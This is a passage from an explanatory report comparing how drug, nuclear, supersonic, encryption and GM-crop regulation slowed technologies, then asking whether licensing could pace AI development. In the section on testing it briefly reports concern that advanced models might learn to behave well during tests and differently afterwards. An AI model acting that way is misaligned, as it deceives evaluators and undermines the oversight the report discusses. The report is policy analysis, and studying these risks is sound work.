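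The amount of evidence the FDA requires has changed more than the wording of its standard. The agency traditionally expected two successful trials, but a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with other confirming evidence. In February 2026 its leaders announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would be the default. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials, so the confirming evidence has to make up the difference when there is only one trial.

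In June 2025 the FDA also announced vouchers meant to cut some reviews from 10 or 12 months to one or two. The agency created the vouchers without a new law, so a later commissioner could end them without one.

### Rewriting the nuclear rules

Nuclear licensing shows that improving a rule can achieve little by itself. In 1989 the NRC introduced Part 52, which lets a company obtain a combined construction and operating licence before it builds. On paper this fixed one of the worst flaws of the old two-step system, but over the next three decades companies began only two projects and finished only one, Vogtle in Georgia.

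Congress tried again in 2019, with a law that required the NRC to write, by the end of 2027, rules suitable for any type of reactor. The existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to seek exemptions. The agency finished the new framework, Part 53, in March 2026, after more than five years of work. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected approvals under the framework to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by at least half.

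A draft NRC analysis from 2023 estimated that the new rules would save the agency and industry $54 million to $68 million for a single applicant. That is a lot for a start-up, but little more than 1 per cent of the cost of a $5 billion plant. The larger saving would come from keeping requirements the same during construction, and it can't be observed until someone builds a plant under the new rules.

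The U.S. *ADVANCE Act of 2024* dealt with fees for advanced reactors, among other things. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs the developer more and costs the agency nothing. Drug user fees, by contrast, came with targets that put some of the pressure on the regulator.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went much further. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a 12-month limit for renewing existing licences. It also ordered what NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish it.

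### What was final by the deadline

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September they had scheduled the most important rules for 2027. The table's 2027 dates come from Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which gives the agency's plans as of 1 September.

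| Subject of the rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Fees | Final, June 2026 |
| Use of test data from government demonstration reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Schedules for contested hearings | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee | Issued November 2026, open to comment until 17 December |
| Security | Due January 2027 |
| Microreactors (very small, factory-built reactors) | Due January 2027 |
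| Environmental reviews | Due February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Due February 2027 |
| Main revision of reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Due February 2027 |

The overhaul centres on the last of these. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to licensing in a generation. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

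Several smaller rules were also final. One of them put an expiry date on the 2009 requirement for reactors to withstand an aircraft impact.

The NRC's new hearing schedules are meant to settle most disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). If a one-year hearing begins only after an 18-month review, the applicant waits 30 months, but if it starts six months into the review, both can finish at month 18. Hearings in the 1970s caused less delay than many people assumed, though, so the actual saving may be smaller.

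The rule on the advisory committee, a group of independent experts who advise on reactor hazards, is less settled. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. The NRC used a shortened procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) gives the December date for comments.

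### Faster decisions under the old rules

The NRC was already working faster before most of the new rules existed. NRC (2026) lists what it had licensed by May 2026:

- a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades;
- a factory to make a new type of reactor fuel;
- the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan;
- another 20 years of operation for 18 existing reactors, one of which got its renewal in under 12 months.

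TerraPower applied in 2024 under the old two-step system, and it still needs an operating licence. Its permit is therefore evidence that enforcement can change before the written rules do. Most of the list also concerns plants that already exist.

The US government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, from about 100 gigawatts to 400. That would take roughly twelve large reactors a year for 25 years, more than China's government has recently been approving. Besides permits, the country would need builders and suppliers, many of which it lost during the decades when almost nobody ordered a reactor.

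### Independence and safety

Critics object to the NRC's changes and to who now controls it. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this, saying the agency made its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

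White House review is also a new veto point. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts the average review at 70 days, and a rule may be reviewed twice, as a proposal and in final form. Two average reviews take about a quarter of an 18-month timetable. The current White House wants looser rules, but a later one could use the same power to delay them, or to block a safety requirement after an accident.

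The rule on demonstration reactors lets companies support their applications with safety findings from the Department of Energy or the Department of War, and the executive order told the NRC not to reopen risks those departments had already dealt with. This raises an older problem, because the Department of Energy also promotes reactors, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly to separate safety decisions from promotion. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

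The NRC is reconsidering its reliance on the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. It is also reconsidering the principle that plants should keep exposure as low as they reasonably can. Whether a change would harm anyone depends on the effects of very low doses, and those effects are too small to measure easily.

Some supporters of reform share part of the concern. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for faster licensing, objected to dropping certain reporting requirements. A House subcommittee approved six nuclear bills in July with support from both parties, but members brought up the advisory committee's role and the loss of NRC staff, according to Nuclear News' *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026). Losing staff could slow the reviews that the reforms are meant to speed up. The 1992 drug law shortened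 drug reviews by paying for more reviewers.

Four nuclear bills became law as part of a wider act on energy permits, which the president signed on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The bills cover hearing procedures, uranium enrichment, NRC pay, and openness about the Department of Energy's safety standards, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. They do not include the 18-month limit on reactor decisions. Nucleation Capital's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would put that limit into law so that the next president could not simply cancel it. The bill was still in committee when the investment firm wrote.

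### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by having military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

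Congress stopped paying for the development of an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the ban. The ban then closed most routes within the United States to any later supersonic aircraft. Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew mainly across the Atlantic until 2003. The ban was one reason airlines bought so few Concordes, and the aircraft's very high running costs were another.

The 1973 rule limits speed, although the harm comes from noise. A quiet supersonic aircraft was as illegal as a loud one, so manufacturers had little reason to develop quiet ones. Engineers nonetheless showed in 2003, using a modified fighter jet, that reshaping an aircraft's nose could soften the sonic boom. Rowe (2026) reports in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* that NASA is now testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump".

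President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The agency published its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. It would replace the ban with a noise-based standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the deadline for final noise standards.

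### Evidence, constituencies and demand

New evidence alone did not loosen these rules quickly. Wardell documented the drug lag in 1973, but the main reforms came between 1988 and 1992, after AIDS had created a group of patients who could name the drugs they were waiting for. The test of a quieter supersonic aircraft came 23 years before the FAA's proposal. In the meantime, start-ups that would gain from repeal began developing supersonic airliners, and the government came to see such aircraft as a matter of national leadership.

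Demand seems to have mattered most for nuclear power. Murphy links the overhaul to growing electricity use by data centres, electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining. Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that December's act came amid rising power costs. Supporters in Congress also want to keep an American lead over other countries. These pressures arrived together, so it is hard to say which was necessary. The 2019 law came before the recent boom in data centres, which suggests the industry and its allies could win some reform without that boom.

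Recombinant DNA is the exception. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within two years of the reassuring evidence from Falmouth, without a new industry or foreign rival forcing the change. It could revise the guidelines without an act of Congress, and the researchers who wanted them loosened sat on its advisory committee.

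## Which features went with a lasting slowdown

How long a rule lasted depended partly on who could revise it, but the four main cases differ in many other ways.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–79 | Drug approval after 1962 | Nuclear licensing in the 1970s | Gene therapy, 1999–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Voluntary moratorium, then guidelines tied to grants | Prior approval | Two licences, with backfits during construction | Clinical holds |
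| Stage restricted | Discovery | Sale, and so testing | Spread | Testing |
| Burden of proof | On scientists who wanted to resume | On the company | On the utility | On the FDA to stop a trial, then on researchers to restart it |
| Chokepoint | NIH grants, from 1976 | Permission to sell in the US | A licence for each plant | Permission to treat patients |
| Number of actors | A few leading laboratories at first | Many companies | Dozens of utilities | Many hospitals, universities and companies |
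| Visibility | Low outside the field | High | Very high | High for trials, low for injuries |
| Who paid for delay | Scientists | Companies, and patients who mostly didn't know | Utilities and their customers | Patients and investors |
| Substitutes | Other experiments, artificial genes | Older drugs | Coal, later gas | Other treatments; for investors, antibodies |
| Reach across borders | Britain, Canada and several western European countries had similar rules | American market only, until Britain followed in 1971 | American plants, though other countries may have copied the rules | American trials only |
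| Size and length | 7 months to 2 years for restricted experiments, up to 4½ years for the strictest | Research cost of a new drug roughly doubled, for about a decade or longer | Cost of a plant perhaps doubled; almost no new projects for decades | About 3 months before the first trials resumed; new trials flat for a decade |
| Confidence that the rule was the cause | High for those experiments, low for the whole field | Fairly high for the 1960s, low after 1971 | Moderate for cost, low for the number of reactors | High for the halted trials, low for the whole field |

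The effects can't be ranked by size, because nobody can convert a doubled research cost into months of lost experiments. The evidence is good for effects that lasted months or a few years, but it is weaker for longer supposed slowdowns, because other causes had more time to act.

### Features that make a rule bind

A rule binds if it makes people who want to continue stop or change what they are doing. Its effect lasts if the field is still behind years later. A rule can bind without having a lasting effect, so the two need separate explanations. For example, the FDA's 2003 hold on retrovirus trials bound completely but began to lift within about three months.

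When the developer carries the burden of proof, any doubt or delay leaves the activity forbidden, which is partly why drug approval slowed so much after 1962. But utilities carried the same burden in the 1960s, when nuclear power grew quickly, so the burden alone doesn't slow a field. A rule can also constrain developers without putting the burden of proof on them, as the gene therapy holds did.

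A chokepoint gives an authority something to withhold. The FDA had one over device companies, but the Bush administration had none over stem cell scientists. The 1974 moratorium is the exception, because scientists followed it before the NIH made any grant conditional on it.

They managed this partly because the field was small and its leaders were the ones asking. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds something similar in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Research on it was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small group can agree to hold back quickly, but one eminent member breaking the agreement may be enough to end it. Legal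 requirements depend less on the field being small, and the 1962 law covered all drug companies even though there were many.

Being able to see violations matters most when people would gain by cheating. A utility can't build a reactor in secret, but a laboratory could quietly break the NIH guidelines, as one did in the race to make insulin. Gene therapy researchers often failed to report injuries promptly, so the FDA was less able to stop dangerous trials than it appeared.

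### Features that make the effect last

The NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines after scientists had largely answered the factual question of whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. Rules about reactors and drugs lasted longer, as one would expect, since no experiment can establish how safe a reactor ought to be, and the question of whether a drug works comes up again with each new one. However, the 2014 pause on risky virus research ended even though the question behind it was still open.

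Delay also lasts longer when the people it harms don't know they are being harmed, as was the case for most patients before the AIDS activists. AI Impacts adds that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. British regulators nonetheless let the London gene therapy trial continue after the leukaemia cases in France. Doctors already knew the children whom a halt would have harmed, and this may have made it harder for regulators to stop the trial.

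Nuclear power fits this explanation less well. Utilities were a fairly small group with billions of dollars at stake, and they still could not get stable rules. Benson attributes this to the industry losing its allies. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among committees less friendly to the industry.

Utilities could also build other kinds of power plants. A good substitute lets people abandon a restricted technology instead of fighting for it, as investors did when they left gene therapy for antibodies. Molecular biologists had no comparable alternative to recombinant DNA, and they kept pressing to use it. Substitutes don't always have this effect. Drug companies kept developing new drugs after 1962 even though doctors had older ones to prescribe.

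Finally, an industry that builds less has fewer chances to learn how to cut costs. AI Impacts notes that the cost of a technology often falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, a country that stops at 8 plants instead of 64 misses three doublings, and its next plant costs nearly twice as much as it would have (1 / 0.8³ = 1.95). This could explain why restarting is hard, but not why American reactors became expensive in the first place, since their costs rose while utilities were still building dozens of them. IFP cites a 1982 analysis of 75 American plants whose final costs were two to four times the first estimates. Overruns that large would discourage buyers even if builders had kept all their expertise.

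### Encryption exports

Two more cases can test these features. The first is encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. Before 1996 the US government regulated exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits as weapons exports, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year it moved control over exports of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for products with a way to recover users' keys.

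The rule had obvious weaknesses, since anyone could copy software and send it abroad undetected, and foreign programmers didn't need American permission to write their own. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

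Some foreign companies got started because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years it grew from almost nothing to 250 employees and took half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the United States had lost sales of other software as well.

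Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, which counted products, not sales. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, which was growing fast. The 1997 survey had found 963 American products and 656 foreign ones, so the controls had not driven the industry out of the country.

The export controls may have done more to slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software. A 1996 government study, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving security features. The controls worked through a small number of large American companies, even though the software itself was easy to copy.

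The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that from January companies could export almost any finished encryption product to non-government customers after a technical review, except to countries under sanctions or embargo. From October they no longer had to wait 30 days before exporting to the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau denied only 9 of the 1,094 licence applications it processed that fiscal year.

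Exporters knew exactly which sales they were losing. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the help they got from bills in Congress and from lawsuits arguing that the controls violated freedom of speech. The Bureau maintained that the controls could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. Outsiders could not easily check this, because a 1996 presidential order had kept the government's evidence about foreign products from the public and the courts. By 2016, foreign encryption products were on sale or free to download all over the world, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

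### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops without passing a law to suspend approvals. ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* dates the last approval before the halt to October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would act to suspend new approvals until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Those rules were not in place until late 2003.

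The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that Europe had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, so the moratorium may not have ended then. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that by 2006 the EU had decided ten applications and was reviewing more than thirty others.

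Little of this recovery reached farmers. Guerrero (2025), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025*, reports that the EU still allows its farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, and that Spain has about 95 per cent of the area. Growth figures in AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) imply that Europe had about 660,000 hectares of GM crops in 2024, or 0.3 per cent of the world's total. Planting kept growing elsewhere. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* gives a record world total of 216 million hectares for 2025, with China's area up by 79 per cent in a year.

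Europe's halt may also have slowed invention in other countries. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a study by Gregory Graff, Alan Bennett and David Zilberman, who traced 558 GM innovations meant to improve the product itself, such as its nutritional content or how it ripens. These innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined. The researchers link the decline to Europe's halt and its influence on regulators in other countries. An industry body paid for part of the study. The evidence is mainly the timing, and the levelling-off began a little before the halt was declared in June 1999.

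Europe's restrictions on GM crops had the features that should make a slowdown last. Farmers could grow conventional crops, and livestock producers could import GM feed, as Spain does on a large scale. The restrictions also reduced sales for American exporters, who don't vote in Europe. American industry groups put the lost exports at about $300 million a year.

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law also covered gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that approval under that law often brings development costs to tens of millions of euros, which shuts out all but large multinationals. It also reports that 92 per cent of recorded edits are small changes that switch off a gene, and that standard tests generally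 can't distinguish such edits from natural mutations. The law still bound seed companies, because they have to register a new variety before selling it. So a product that is almost impossible to detect can still be easy to regulate if its makers need to sell it openly.

The EU adopted a new law for gene-edited plants, Regulation 2026/1388, on 17 June 2026. It distinguishes two categories.

- Category 1 plants are ones that meet criteria for being equivalent to conventional plants. They will get a simplified procedure.
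- Category 2 plants stay under the GM rules, with some adaptations. Member states may ban farmers from growing them, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

Organic farmers may use neither, and the law does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. The European Commission states that the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and that the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then. The looser rules will therefore take effect almost thirty years after the last approval before the moratorium, and they will not apply to older kinds of GM crop.

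The rules probably don't explain all of Europe's lag in gene editing. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count only about ten edited varieties with commercial approval worldwide, all in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, so Europe has not yet missed much.

### Where restricted work goes

How much work the whole world loses from one country's rule depends on how much of the stopped work moves abroad. If the country does a share s of the world's work, the rule stops a fraction c of that share, and a fraction m of the stopped work moves abroad, the world loses s × c × (1 − m) of its work. With s at 60 per cent, c at 50 per cent and m at a third, the world loses 20 per cent. If all the stopped work moves, the world loses nothing. If foreign regulators copy the rule, as Graff and colleagues suspect some did with crops, the world can lose more work than the rule stopped at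 home.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that m is usually small for invention. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and these clusters are so hard to build that when regulation destroys one, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. Copying an existing technology is much easier. Heninger's example is Covid-19 vaccines. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

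Planting GM crops and selling encryption mostly meant using known methods, so their spread abroad fits Heninger's distinction. But encryption also had inventors outside the United States. Hoffman and colleagues list strong ciphers from Switzerland and Canada, and a Japanese one that Mitsubishi was building into its products. A field that needs only skilled people and ordinary computers may have clusters of inventors in several countries, and a rule in one would leave the others free to continue.

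### How the lists of restrained technologies came about

The problem with all these cases is that people remember them because a slowdown followed. Historians rarely study early rules that changed nothing.

Studying only the technologies that slowed can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 200 technologies faced early rules and 20 of them slowed for decades. If 18 of those 20 had a chokepoint, someone who studied only the 20 would conclude that chokepoints matter a great deal. But if 162 of the other 180 also had one, the chokepoint made no difference, because 10 per cent of technologies with a chokepoint slowed (18 of 180) and so did 10 per cent of those without one (2 of 20).

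Two collections contain far more than the usual handful of examples. Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned, and says that many still need much more analysis. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The examples also include cases outside this definition, such as the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom that nobody introduced until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it.

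AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up out of concern about harms that would not fall directly on them. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases they investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also includes about a dozen plausible cases they have not investigated, such as airships and fracking.

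Maas argues that such lists miss a lot of restraint, because people remember the weapons that countries built, while those they declined to build get little attention or look in hindsight as though they would never have worked. By Maas's count, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. These cases are good evidence that restraint happens. But even a longer list of restrained technologies can't show how often rules succeed, because it leaves out the technologies that rules failed to slow.

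The motives are often uncertain too. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and names costs as one reason for giving up nuclear-powered aircraft. AI Impacts is mainly unsure who was really tempted. Challenge trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them, so the companies may not have been tempted to run them.

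AI Impacts writes that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, but that is roughly the whole increase in their cost, and regulation explains only part of it.

### What six cases can show

With so many features and so few cases, some feature is likely to fit by luck. If ten features were each present or absent at random in four cases, two with lasting slowdowns and two without, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both cases with lasting slowdowns and neither of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is 48 per cent. With six cases it falls to 15 per cent, which is still too high for much confidence in a perfect match. The cases also aren't independent, because the same agency ran two of them and five involve mainly American rules.

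A single case can still refute a general claim. The 1974 moratorium, for instance, refutes the claim that scientists never halt work unless the law forces them to. But six cases can't show how likely a new rule is to slow a field. To estimate that, someone would have to start with a list of early rules, including those that made no difference, and find out what happened to each technology.

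## Whether approval or licensing could pace AI development

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked US senators to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. People were soon arguing over an "FDA for AI", and R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* warned that such an agency would bring technological stagnation. The United States still has no such agency, but in June 2026 the US government restricted the release of models from two companies.

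Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as rules that make a company test a product before taking it further, and that let a regulator use the results to decide whether the company may take some or all of the next steps. President Biden's 2023 order did not meet this definition, because it required developers to report certain test results but did not make anything depend on the government's approval. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests, not the agency's decision. A company that expects to bring more products to the same regulator also has a strong reason to behave well.

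### Chips, data centres and a few companies

American export controls could not contain encryption partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could write the software. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the companies supplying this computing power, or a regulator measuring it, might notice an unreported training run. An authority that controlled access to the chips could also prevent such a run, so regulators could intervene while a model is being developed as well as when it is sold.

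The number of companies is small too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, another article by Conner, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can get to know them all.

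Regulating AI by computing power works better for new abilities than for old ones. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. After 3.3 years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about a tenth as many, and developers would not have to report a model trained at that level. The threshold would still cover the largest new models, so it could help to pace the development of new abilities while doing little to stop existing dangerous ones from spreading.

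### Copies, changing products and other countries

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Regulating publication in advance may also be difficult, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to do so, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

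An unreleased model can also be dangerous, because a thief who copied its weights could use it at once, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval to start a large training run, to make certain changes to a trained model, or to operate a data centre that trains and stores regulated models.

The regulated product would also be hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule, but other companies can change an AI model by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning) or by connecting it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. Either change can alter the risk. If 200 companies adapted one model and each updated its version monthly, a regulator that treated every update as a new product would face 2,400 applications a year. A regulator that approved only the original might miss the version that caused harm,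 and could not be sure that safety data from one version applied to another.

The companies that adapt a model may also know less about it than its developer does. In medicine, doctors decide who gets a drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, but AI has few professions or institutions that do similar work.

Approval rules would also have to deal with developers in other countries, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A dangerous heart drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms people who have never used it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. Strict rules in one country might push laboratories and data centres into another. This did not happen with drugs, because Europe eventually moved towards the stricter American approach.

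### Training, internal use and release

Much of the argument about licensing concerns release. A government could also require permission earlier, with quite different effects on the pace of development.

| Permission needed before | What an authority could examine | What has to wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips, electricity use and data centres | The model itself and everything after it | Nobody can test the model yet |
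| Internal use | The developer's own records | Use of the model in research, including research on its successor | Outsiders see very little |
| Release | Tests of the finished model | Sales and public use | The developer can keep using the model |

Requiring permission before training would restrain development most directly, but the regulator would have to decide with little evidence. A drug company seeking permission for human trials at least has results from animals, whereas an AI developer would have only tests of smaller or older models. If the developer also needed permission to release the model, it would have to spend most of the project's money before getting a final answer, as nuclear utilities did in the 1970s.

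A rule about internal use would have to let staff use the model enough to test it. Drug law deals with a similar problem by letting human trials begin unless the FDA objects. But a clinical trial involves patients, doctors and usually a hospital, any of whom might report a breach. An AI developer can run a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Amodei's proposed "speed limits" for AI systems that help build their successors would have to work during internal use, where enforcement is hardest.

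A requirement to get permission before release is easiest to enforce when customers use a model through the developer's computers, because the developer can shut off access. The requirement affects development only indirectly, by delaying income and what the company learns from customers.

### Testing for harms that nobody has seen

Carpenter and Ezell think the tests may be the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate its probability from trials. People can name some possible AI disasters but cannot say how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined.

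A developer can run far more tests than a drug company can recruit patients, but those tests can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million uses. A programme of 100,000 tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.999999^100,000 = 0.905), yet at 100 million uses a day it would happen about 100 times a day. Even that small chance of detection assumes that the tests resemble real use.

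Tests may not reveal all the ways a model could misbehave. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but they look for kinds of misbehaviour they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also cite concern that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

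This uncertainty makes the effect on pace hard to predict. A regulator might never approve anything if it demanded proof of safety, or might approve everything quickly if it accepted whatever tests existed. The recombinant DNA rules loosened as reassuring evidence came in, but evidence about one AI model would not establish whether a more capable one was safe, so a strict rule could last a long time.

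Somebody also has to check that companies do the tests properly. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that AI developers face far less oversight. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete the studies they promise once a drug is on the market. Researchers who checked five years after the 2008 drug approvals found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

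### Conditions under which approval might work

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. They suggest learning from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report test results and accidents. Regulators could find out which definitions work and which tests predict real harm, and researchers could agree on standard methods. Approval would also need a way to detect unreported development, companies able to comply, and some coordination between countries.

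Drug regulation grew this way. The federal government could remove bad drugs from sale decades before it could demand proof that a new one worked, and the stricter rules depended on advances in statistics and pharmacology. But the process took most of a century, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen while AI regulators were still learning, and that the world might struggle to recover.

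The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on a meeting of experts on drugs, law and AI, many of whom concluded that AI did not need an FDA, at least in the same form. The institute thinks the FDA's approach fits particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a system for reading X-rays finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single task to judge it by. For those models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system, and requiring developers to document how they built the model and what data they used.

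Requiring approval for particular uses of AI would mainly slow its spread into hospitals, banks and other workplaces. It could reduce the money available for frontier research, but it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

AI Now found that the FDA's greatest strength is its control over market entry. Large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense, but a drug company that cannot sell its drug has little choice but to produce the evidence. The institute wants AI developers to provide evidence of benefits as well as safety, because otherwise nobody can weigh one against the other. This would require more than a safety test does and, judging by drug companies' experience after 1962, could be expensive.

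The institute also worries about who would pay for the regulator. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work. An AI agency might have a further conflict of interest, because it would probably need to run its tests on cloud computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products it would have to judge.

### The American release controls of 2026

In 2024 AI Now could find no gate to the AI market comparable to the FDA's. Two years later the US government improvised one.

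President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The public might wait longer. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or releasing AI models.

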